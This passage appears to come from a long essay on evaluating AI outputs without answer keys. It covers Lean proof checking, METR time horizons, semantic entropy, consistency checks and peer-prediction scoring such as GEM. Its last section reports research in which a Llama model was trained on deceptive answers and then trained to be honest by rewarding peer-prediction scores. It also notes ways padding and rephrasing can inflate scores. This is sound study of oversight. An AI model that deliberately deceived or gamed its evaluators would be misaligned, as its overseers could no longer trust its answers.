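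Someone therefore has to decide whether the formal statement and the paper's claim mean the same thing, which brings back the problem in premise 1. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper, not the conjecture itself.

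According to Xena, a human expert in Lean can usually make this comparison easily. It becomes much harder when the statement relies on concepts missing from Mathlib, Lean's library of definitions and theorems that human experts have checked. One Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib just to state the conjecture.

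Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large family of algebraic structures. The company Axiom produced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. These include definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The author considers the fact that Axiom's system proved the statement to be the strongest evidence that it is right. This is presumably because a wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

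Running the checker can be difficult too. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code. Xena reports that an attempt to check it ran out of memory, and that the check succeeded only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Tests can check programs in a similar way, by running them on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. This check is weaker, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Neither check covers everything a reader might care about. A mathematician who reads one of OpenAI's papers may also want to know whether it explains its ideas clearly and whether the theorem is important, which Lean cannot check.

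### Tasks that are hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is best known for measuring their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's November 20 update, reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. To calculate a time horizon, METR has to count each attempt as a success or a failure, as premise 3 requires.

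METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If both findings hold, a design can clear METR's bar without being useful to its staff.

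These scores can show whether models are improving, but not how fast. "Borderline above the bar" is better than "clearly below the bar", but the scores don't measure how much better, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are also improving on hard-to-score tasks. Matt Putz, a contributor to the METR report, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

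In another METR task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. This result depends on premise 4, because measuring how well a grader did requires some standard for how good each argument is.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tried to create such a standard for choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test uses only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. Human researchers agree with its 92 answers an estimated 77% of the time, whereas the model Claude Fable 5 agreed with 60%. Guessing would give about 50%, and with only 92 pairs a score can easily be ten percentage points too high or too low by chance, so the model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

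Keeping only confident judgements makes it more plausible that the remaining pairs have a correct answer. But it also removes the pairs that experts found hardest to decide, so Baig and colleagues cannot tell from this test how well a model would handle them.

The most precise evidence about AI progress comes from tasks with checkable answers, which may not be typical. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these areas, which also suit reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for successful outputs, because a computer can check the results automatically. These checks make it easy to both test and train models on such tasks, so progress on proofs may overstate progress on essays.

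OpenAI has found that its models do less well on real tasks assigned by its employees than on the tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America. However, METR's tasks were both easier to do and easier to check, so the difficulty of checking may not be the reason for the gap.

### Measuring disagreement by distance

Corrada-Emmanuel expects that other kinds of output could have logics of their own. The paper's example is regressors, programs that estimate a number instead of choosing a label. It suggests summarising their disagreements by the differences between their estimates, but does not develop the idea.

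Suppose two surveyors estimate the depth of a lake at the same spot, one at 3 metres and the other at 5. Their errors add up to at least 2 metres whatever the true depth, so at least one surveyor is wrong by 1 metre or more. Likewise, if their estimates at many spots differ by 2 metres on average, at least one surveyor has an average error of 1 metre or more. Agreement still doesn't show that either surveyor is right, because both could be wrong by the same 10 metres. This argument no longer needs premise 3, because it allows errors of any size.

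To apply it to essays, an evaluator would need a way to measure the distance between two texts. Software can do this by converting each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings tend to have similar lists, and then calculating the distance between the lists.

The harder problem is that the lake has only one true depth, while a question can have many good essays. Let s be the largest distance between any two good essays, and let an essay's error be its distance from the nearest good one. Then for any two essays x and y:

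error of x + error of y ≥ distance between x and y − s

This is because a route from x to the nearest good essay, then to the good essay nearest to y, and finally to y is at least as long as the direct distance from x to y. The first and last parts of the route are the two errors, and the middle part is no longer than s, so the errors must add up to at least the direct distance minus s.

The argument about labels is a special case. If any two different labels are a distance of 1 apart, and only one label is right, then s is 0. Two experts who choose different labels therefore have errors totaling at least 1, so at least one of them is wrong. For the two good essays on compulsory voting, s is at least as large as the distance between them, which makes the right-hand side zero or negative, so the inequality rules out nothing.

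An evaluator can treat disagreement between two essays as proof of an error only if they know that the essays are further apart than any two good essays can be. The distance must also reflect quality, so that a bad essay isn't close to a good one just because it covers the same topic in similar words. But an evaluator who can't recognise a good essay has no way to know how widely good essays vary.

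Some writing tasks leave less room for variation. Two good translations of a short safety instruction should mean nearly the same thing, so a large difference in meaning is strong evidence that at least one is faulty.

Marks are easier to compare than essays. If two examiners give the same essay 60 and 74 out of 100, and the essay deserves one particular mark, at least one examiner is off by 7 marks or more. But if several marks would be equally fair, both examiners may be right.

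## Comparing answers by meaning across repeated and related questions

A language model that answers the same arithmetic question 40 times will often give several different answers, because it picks each word partly at random. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes a method, called self-consistency, that samples many answers, ignores the reasoning in each and takes the most frequent final answer. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with a vote among 40.

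The vote can succeed even when most of the answers are wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. Suppose 12 of its 40 answers are right and the other 28 are spread evenly over seven wrong numbers, four on each. The right answer wins by 12 votes to 4. But if 13 of the wrong answers were the same number, that number would win. Drawing more answers wouldn't help, because the vote converges on the answer the model gives most often.

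Wang and colleagues note that the method works only if the final answer comes from a fixed set. Their program reads the number after the words "The answer is" and counts how often each number appears. If the answers are essays, no two are identical, so they all tie with one vote each. They write that extending the method to open text would require a good measure of consistency between answers, such as whether two answers agree or contradict each other.

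An evaluator can avoid defining what counts as a match by having a model compare the answers. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) puts all the sampled answers into one prompt and asks the model to select the most consistent one. In one example, the answers are lists of names and no two lists match exactly, but the model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others. The evaluator can't be sure, however, what the model is counting as a match. According to *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025), the choosing model may also add its own bias. The prompt grows with every answer, so long answers soon fill the model's context window.

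### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before counting them. They treat two answers as equivalent if each follows from the other, a test known as two-way entailment. A language model applies this test to each pair it compares, given the question, so "Paris" can match "The capital of France is Paris".

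The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten.
2. Compare each answer with one member of each existing cluster. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that cluster, and if it matches no cluster, it starts a new one.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread over the clusters.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each cluster, then:

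semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

This version needs only the text of the answers, so it suits black-box evaluation. Another version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, and the two performed about equally well.

Suppose a model is asked eight times for the cause of a patient's chest pain. Seven answers mean "heart attack" in various wordings and one means "a blood clot in the lung". The shares are 7/8 and 1/8, so the entropy is 0.117 + 0.260 = 0.38 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the answers split four to four, the entropy is 0.69 nats. Both cases have two clusters, so counting clusters would not distinguish them.

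| Eight answers split as | Clusters | Semantic entropy (nats) | Most that can be right, if only one meaning is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| 7–1 | 2 | 0.38 | 7 |
| 4–4 | 2 | 0.69 | 4 |
| All different | 8 | 2.08 | 1 |

The last column applies the earlier counting argument to a single expert's repeated answers. The argument is a proof if the clusters are correct and the question has one right answer. Semantic entropy is used more ambitiously, to predict whether the model's main answer is wrong, and that prediction needs evidence.

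Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with answers about a sentence long. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the wrong one has the higher entropy about 79% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and entropy calculated without grouping by meaning gave 69%. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. Sampling several answers also adds five to ten times the computation of a single answer, according to *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024). The method in that paper estimates the entropy from one answer instead, but it is less accurate and needs access to the model's inner workings.

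Two-way entailment can be too strict even for single sentences. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

### Essays rarely entail each other

One essay entails another only if everything in the second follows from the first. Suppose two 1,000-word essays make 40 claims each, and any claim in one has a 95% chance of following from the other. If these chances are independent, the first essay entails the second with probability 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, and the two entail each other with probability 0.95⁸⁰, or under 2%. Two essays that agree on nearly everything would therefore almost always be put in different clusters. Eight such essays, each in its own cluster, would score 2.08,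 the maximum, which is also the score for eight essays that contradict one another throughout.

Entailment clustering can fail on answers much shorter than 1,000 words. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) tried it on recommendations of roughly 50 to 120 tokens (words or pieces of words). Nearly every recommendation formed its own cluster, so the inconsistency scores were too high to distinguish models. They then relaxed the rule to require no contradiction and entailment in only one direction instead of both. This barely helped, because most pairs of recommendations neither entailed nor contradicted each other.

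Farquhar and colleagues evaluate long texts by splitting them into claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online, and extracted 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim could answer. Asking GPT-4 to rewrite each sentence would not have worked, because the new sentence might describe the person's family where the old one described their job. GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over the questions. These scores identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

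Splitting a text into claims and turning each into a question lets clustering work again, because a question like "Where did she study?" usually has one right answer. This works less well on an essay about compulsory voting. A claim about turnout in Australia leads to a factual question, but the thesis leads to "Should voting be compulsory?", and a model might give different answers to that without making a mistake. Splitting also loses the order of the argument and the weight given to each reason, as does claim-by-claim grading.

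### The military crisis study

After entailment clustering failed, Shrivastava and colleagues measured inconsistency as 1 minus a rescaled BERTScore, which doesn't require clusters. BERTScore converts each token into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each token with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. Identical texts have an inconsistency score of 0, and unrelated ones, such as "i like apples" and "she dislikes driving", score about 1.

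To find out what intermediate scores mean, they had GPT-4o mini edit answers to general questions. The mean score was 0.08 when it replaced words with synonyms, 0.17 when it reordered clauses or sentences, and 0.37 when it changed the meaning but kept the structure. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

They then asked five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to advise the US president in a fictional crisis with China over Taiwan. In each of 20 simulations per model, they collected 20 free-form recommendations and averaged the score over all 190 pairs. All five models scored well above the levels for synonyms and reordering. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and the highest average for a set of 20 recommendations was 0.73.

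That 0.73 is about twice the score for changed meaning, but it doesn't show that the recommendations differed twice as much. The validation compared each text with an edited copy of itself, which kept most of the original's words or structure even when the edit reversed the meaning. Repeatedly sampling a consistent model produces texts written separately that say the same thing, and the validation didn't test such pairs. They could score above 0.25 just because they share less wording.

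The published examples suggest that some pairs score above the threshold even though they give similar advice. Two recommendations from GPT-3.5 Turbo score 0.39, above the mean for reversed meanings, but both advise de-escalating, contacting the other side to seek a diplomatic solution and protecting naval or military personnel. A pair that scores 0.83 does conflict, since one text advises keeping up a strong military presence and the other advises immediate de-escalation. The highest scores are therefore better evidence of conflicting advice than scores just above the threshold.

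Shrivastava and colleagues also had the models rank 19 fixed options, from a high-level visit to a full nuclear attack. GPT-4, the least consistent model in free text, was among the most consistent in ranking, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least consistent. At least for GPT-4, consistency in ranking was a poor predictor of consistency in free text.

Rewording the scenario also changed the recommendations, even with random sampling turned off. When the prompt's meaning stayed the same, rewording caused significantly less inconsistency than sampling at the default setting. In the detailed results, prompt changes mattered more than sampling only when randomness was very low or the changes were larger, such as a different conflict. The paper's abstract suggests more broadly that rewording can matter more than sampling for most of the models.

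Later crisis studies use newer models but tend to return to fixed options. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play a nuclear crisis game against one another, choosing each turn from described actions that ranged from surrender to nuclear launch. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) repeats each scenario, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Fixed options make choices easy to count and compare, but they exclude any action the designers did not think of.

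### Clustering in embedding space

Software can also compare whole texts by their embeddings, lists of numbers used to measure how far apart two texts are in meaning. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) sample up to 256 answers, embed each one and group those that lie close together. They then select the answer nearest the centre of the largest group. No two answers need to entail each other, so the method can still select one when the texts are long.

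They compared this choice with picking an answer at random. The table gives their results for two small models with 256 sampled answers. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words a summary shares with a reference summary, here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Task | Llama 8B, random | Llama 8B, chosen | Qwen 8B, random | Qwen 8B, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (% correct) | 52.8 | 63.9 | 84.5 | 89.9 |
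| Code (% correct) | 66.0 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 88.1 |
| News summaries (ROUGE-1) | 29.2 | 30.0 | 27.8 | 28.2 |

Ontalvilla and colleagues report gains of up to 17 points in mathematics, 4 in code and about 1 ROUGE point in summarization. But their tables show a mathematics gain of about 12 points at most when the method compares whole solutions. The gain reaches 16.4 only when a program first extracts the final answer from each solution, which turns the text back into a label. Ordinary majority voting on those extracted answers scored higher, at 71.9% against the method's 69.2%.

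The gain was smallest on summaries, the most open of the three tasks, and a larger model, Qwen 32B, showed no gain. Ontalvilla and colleagues suggest two reasons. Summaries of one article by one model may be so alike that it hardly matters which one the method picks, and ROUGE may score a good summary too low when its wording differs from the reference.

A more basic reason may be that a mathematics problem has one right answer, while an article has many good summaries. Correct mathematics solutions have something in common that wrong ones lack, so the largest group is often the correct one. When Ontalvilla and colleagues chose the solution farthest from the centre, Llama's accuracy fell to 30%. The summary in the middle is the most typical, but not necessarily the best. It may leave out a crucial detail because most of the others do.

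These results can't show which explanation is right. Finding the best of the 256 summaries for each article would show the most that any selection method could gain. Having people grade the chosen summaries would show whether they improved in ways ROUGE doesn't measure. The table also can't rank the tasks exactly, because ROUGE points and percentage points of accuracy are different units.

Asking the model itself to pick the most consistent summary did worse than choosing at random. With Llama, it scored between 28.2 and 28.8, compared with 29.2 for a random choice. The same request helped on mathematics, and it beat embeddings when there were only four or eight solutions from Qwen. Models seem able to recognise agreement when there is a single answer, but they don't seem to favour summaries that are closer to the reference.

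### Checks across related questions

A model that repeats the same mistake every time passes all of these tests. Changing the question can expose it. Fluri and colleagues, whose framework requires a relation Q between answers whenever a relation P holds between questions, applied it to forecasts that nobody could yet score. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 about events years ahead and checked four rules:

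| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Records and running totals move in only one direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires that the chance of A times the chance of B given A equal the chance of B times the chance of A given B. Random variation doesn't explain most of the violations. When Fluri and colleagues asked exactly the same question four times, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as when they reworded the question.

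They also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made some of the criminal records worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it for a worse record. Calling this an error assumes a principle about bail that logic alone doesn't require, that a longer criminal record should never help a suspect.

In chess, a targeted search for positions likely to cause problems found up to nine times as many large inconsistencies as random sampling. A model that passes a random check may therefore have faults that a targeted search would find.

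Training or prompting a model to pass one check may not make it more consistent in general. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those of Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%.

A newer check compares a model's answers across languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, compared English and Japanese prompts about nuclear crises. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, some models recommended a strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese. This difference proves an error only if the crisis has a single right answer.

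### Building such a check for prose

When each question has one true answer, Q only has to hold between those answers. With prose, many answers may be good, so Q must hold between every good answer to the first task and every good answer to the second. If a pair of texts breaks Q, at least one of them is faulty. Q therefore cannot require the same thesis, structure or emphasis, but it can include some requirements that any competent writer would meet. The following examples are hypothetical.

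| Change to the task | What every good pair of texts must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Reorder the sections of a financial report before asking for a summary | Any sales figure for the same year is the same in both summaries |
| Add a severe penicillin allergy to a patient's notes | The new treatment plan does not recommend penicillin |
| Ask for an essay against compulsory voting instead of for it | The two essays do not contradict each other about past turnout |

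In each row, the evaluator knows what changed and which part of a good answer the change affects. This is harder with a prompt like "write a more moving poem", where no particular line has to change or stay the same. The requirements also cover only part of each text, so two summaries can give the same sales figure and both be unreadable.

A human or model judge must also read the texts to decide whether they meet the requirement. In the bail test, the answer was "yes", "no" or "undecided", so a program could check it. With prose, the judge has to decide whether two passages about turnout contradict each other or describe different elections. Mistaking different elections for a contradiction produces a false alarm, so we can be no more confident in a reported violation than in the judge's reading.

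In *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measured how rewording a question affects the consistency of free-text answers. Earlier work counted the share of answer pairs that were identical. Raj and colleagues instead scored how similar the answers were in meaning, so that "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" would count as consistent. Repeating one question would have greatly overstated the consistency of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which scored 82 out of 100 when only the amount of randomness varied but 54 when the question was reworded.

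### Repeated errors and legitimate variety

Answers with low semantic entropy are more trustworthy on average for the kinds of question Farquhar and colleagues tested. They designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and state that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. In Ding's data, almost half of the high-agreement answers to hard science questions were wrong. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a medical review, describes low-entropy answers as more trustworthy and the method as ready to use as a safety gate. However, a clinic that used low entropy as its only safeguard would let through a mistake the model had learned from its training data.

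Raj and colleagues found no correlation between consistency and accuracy. This seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' results, but the two studies made different comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to compare questions put to one model, and the model was more often wrong on questions where its answers varied more in meaning. Raj and colleagues also compared models, and in one family the larger models were more consistent but tended to be less truthful. Their questions came from a test of common misconceptions, on which a model can be consistently wrong by repeating what many people believe. Consistency can therefore help to find one model's weak answers without showing which of two models is better.

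A model's consistent answer can be right even when it contradicts the answer key. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had a Llama model solve grade-school mathematics problems 50 times each. They picked out 18 problems on which its answers were fairly consistent but matched the key at most 10% of the time. Eight of the 18 had a wrong key or an ambiguous question. The other ten look like errors that the model repeated. Someone had to read the problems to separate the two groups, because the model's answers were fairly consistent in both.

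Low entropy also doesn't show that an explanation explains anything. As *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* points out, a model can give an explanation with statistical confidence even when it fails to explain. For example, a model might say in ten different ways that a drug causes sleep because it is a sedative. The ten texts would agree without giving a cause.

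Varied answers don't prove an error when a question has several good answers. An expert asked repeatedly for a prime between 10 and 20 could switch among 11, 13, 17 and 19, giving a semantic entropy of up to ln 4, or 1.39, without making a mistake. Nobody knows how many good answers an essay question has, so no level of entropy proves an error there.

The crisis study may show this effect. All five models became more consistent when Shrivastava and colleagues added a specific incident, in which a US destroyer fired on Chinese militia vessels. They attribute the change to the incident leaving fewer reasonable options. If they are right, the earlier inconsistency reflected the wider range of sensible advice as well as the models' unreliability.

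In some tasks, the evaluator wants variety. Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use high semantic entropy as a measure of creativity. One of their tasks is to solve practical problems using everyday objects in unusual ways. At each step, the model proposes ten ways to continue, and the entropy measures how many different ideas they contain. Three people compared models on 50 of these problems and judged which showed the greater breadth of ideas. The entropy scores agreed with the majority verdict more closely (kappa of 0.56) than a measure based on embeddings did (0.49).

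A set of ideas can be varied but useless, so Tan and colleagues have a panel of judges separately assess whether each solution is feasible, safe and effective. Larger and newer models did not consistently produce more varied ideas. Tan and colleagues suggest that training that rewards correct solutions may make models less likely to explore alternatives.

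## Scoring an answer by how well it predicts other answers

Peer prediction evaluates experts without an answer key. An answer scores well if it helps predict what another expert, the peer, said about the same thing. For example, if one honest review of a restaurant complains about slow service, another honest review is more likely to mention it too, even if the two share no sentences and neither follows from the other.

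Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised the method to reward people for honest reviews. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would encourage some of them to lie. In their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good product pleases 85% of its buyers and a bad one pleases 45%, so the average chance of pleasing a buyer is 65%. A disappointed buyer should lower that estimate for the next buyer, but only to 54%, so a buyer rewarded for agreement does better by claiming to be pleased.

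Miller and colleagues instead use each report to forecast the peer's report, and reward the accuracy of the forecast. If a buyer reports disappointment, the forecast gives the peer a 54% chance of being pleased. If the buyer reports being pleased, the forecast is 71%. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the peer actually reported. On average, a disappointed buyer can expect:

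honest report: 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69

false report: 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75

An honest report loses less on average because the logarithmic rule gives the best average score to a forecast that uses the true probabilities, and only an honest report leads to the forecast that the buyer believes. This assumes that the peer is honest too.

### The score for text

This scheme needs to know how likely each report is, given another. For text, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, get these probabilities from a language model, here called the predictor. The version of the score that later work uses to evaluate answers is:

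score = log Pr(peer's answer | this answer) − log Pr(peer's answer)

The predictor assigns a probability to each token in the peer's actual text, given the tokens before it, and generates no text itself. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so the text's log probability is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities. Suppose one doctor describes a patient's chest pain as sudden, tearing and spreading to the back, and the peer's answer is "aortic tear". The probabilities in this example are invented, and each word counts as one token.

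| Token in the peer's answer | Probability without the first doctor's answer | Probability with it | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| aortic | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | ln 5 = 1.6 |
| tear | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | ln 2 = 0.7 |
| Whole answer | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | ln 10 = 2.3 |

A generic answer, such as "chest pain has many possible causes", would leave the probability at about 1 in 1,000 and score about 0. A misleading answer that lowered it to 1 in 10,000 would score −2.3.

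The evaluator can treat the experts as black boxes but must see the probabilities that the predictor gives to a text someone else wrote. Open models provide these, but commercial chatbots usually don't. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that works with any chatbot. It splits the peer's review into separate judgements, asks the chatbot how strongly the first review supports or contradicts each one, from 3 to −3, and adds up the ratings. They describe this as a rough substitute for the probabilities, not an accurate estimate of them.

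### Why garbling an answer cannot help

If the predictor's probabilities are right, the average score over many tasks equals the mutual information between the two experts' answers, which is how much one answer reveals about the other:

I(X; Y) = Σ Pr(x, y) log [Pr(x, y) / (Pr(x) Pr(y))]

The sum runs over all possible pairs of answers. It is zero if the answers are independent, and otherwise positive.

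*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) uses the example of a fair coin that two experts observe imperfectly. If each reports the wrong side 10% of the time, independently of the other, the mutual information between their reports is 0.22 nats. If one expert then reverses a random 10% of their own reports, the mutual information falls to 0.14 nats. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, an expert cannot raise the mutual information by changing an answer afterwards, unless the expert looks at the task or the peer's answer again. Deleting sentences, adding noise and padding the text therefore cannot raise it.

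The theorem compares an answer only with garbled versions of itself, so it doesn't rank two reviews that make different good points. It also allows some false answers to score as well as true ones. For example, an expert who always swaps heads and tails reveals as much about the peer's reports as an honest one, once the predictor accounts for the swap.

A real predictor's probabilities are estimates. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, prove that if the estimates are within ε of the truth in KL divergence (the average loss in log score from using the wrong probabilities), an informative answer scores on average at most ε less than a garbled version of it. They acknowledge that requiring the estimates to be this accurate is a strong assumption.

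Xu and colleagues also checked whether the estimates are coherent. For true probabilities, Pr(x) Pr(y | x) must equal Pr(y) Pr(x | y). Across 5,328 pairs of reviews, the two products had a rank correlation of 0.94 but were not equal. This check is lenient because both products depend heavily on how long the reviews are.

Mutual information is hard to estimate from the reports alone, even when the reports are simple. According to *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026), a measure that garbling the reports cannot increase has no unbiased estimate from three or fewer pairs of reports, unless the measure is always zero. Using a language model avoids this problem because the model supplies probabilities it learned elsewhere, but any errors in those probabilities enter the estimate too.

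### GEM and peer reviews of research papers

Xu and colleagues designed their score, GEM, for tasks like reviewing research papers. Two reviews can help predict each other just because they share a style or topic. To remove such shortcuts, GPT-4o first rewrites each review as a list of short statements, such as "The reviewer criticizes ...". A second version, GEM-S, also gives the predictor the paper's abstract in both terms of the formula, so a review gets no credit for repeating the abstract.

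They compared the scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals. The rank correlation was 0.43 for GEM and 0.48 for GEM-S, against 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as a judge. Without the rewriting step, the correlation was 0.30. BERTScore, the similarity measure from the military crisis study, did not correlate significantly with the grades.

GEM did better than the judge in some other tests. Xu and colleagues took human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and changed them in six ways. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score moved. A good measure's score should fall in the first three rows and not rise in the last three.

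| Change to the review | GEM | GEM-S | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.40 | −0.41 | −1.29 |
| Delete them and have GPT-4o fill the gaps | −0.31 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | −0.19 | −0.57 | +0.72 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Add meaningless sentences | −0.06 | −0.07 | +0.11 |

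The third row shows the largest contrast. The judge preferred invented reviews, written from the abstract alone, to reviews by people asked to assess the whole paper. But the judge was much better at noticing missing sentences.

GEM's resistance to manipulation depends on the model that does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 90B in that step, padding raised the GEM score by 0.14, slightly more than it had raised the judge's score. Rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised the GEM score by 0.12, and the correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.27.

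Xu and colleagues then used GEM to compare 20 language models as reviewers, in a benchmark called GRE-bench. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, and larger models tended to score higher than smaller ones in the same family. Several models beat the average human reviewer on GEM and GEM-S. But the human reviewers scored highest when the predictor also saw the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated. Xu and colleagues suggest that models repeat these points from the paper, while people often leave them out.

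The basic GEM score can produce odd rankings. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 17.3, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.3, though it scored higher on both versions of the score that remove what the authors said. GEM may therefore measure how well a review covers the usual points more than how well it analyses the paper.

The benchmark also needs reviews written by people. Xu and colleagues warn that GPT-4o might unfairly get the highest score if it wrote all the reference reviews. They planned to update the benchmark with new reviews every year, but finding ones written by people is getting harder. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) cites estimates that 15% to 21% of reviews at recent leading conferences show signs of help from a language model, and notes that detectors are unreliable.

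### Peer prediction against deceptive models

Qiu and colleagues use the same score to evaluate models that may be trying to deceive the evaluator. Several models answer a question, and each answer's scores against all the others are summed across all predictors. The prompt introduces two students, Alice and Bob, with their answers to three earlier questions. The predictor then sees Alice's answer to a new question and gives the probability of Bob's. A second prompt leaves Alice out, and the difference between the two log probabilities is Alice's score against Bob.

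Honesty is provably an equilibrium under this scoring method, meaning that if everyone else is honest, no model can raise its expected score by answering dishonestly. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof requires all the models and predictors to share a prior, which means they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers before seeing any.

Qiu and colleagues call this condition unrealistic and prove a second theorem for models with different priors. Under this theorem, honesty is approximately the best policy if the pool of models and predictors is large and representative enough. For answers of fewer than 1,024 characters, with a tolerance of 0.1 and very modest disagreement (constants that add up to 1), their formula requires about 800,000 models and as many predictors. A smaller pool may be enough in practice, but the theorem's guarantee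 does not cover experiments like theirs, one of which used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model.

Those experiments used 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and philosophy. The models had to answer in free text, even when a question was originally multiple-choice. Every question had a checkable answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy. The results therefore don't cover essays or other tasks without such an answer.

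In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge instead recovered less.

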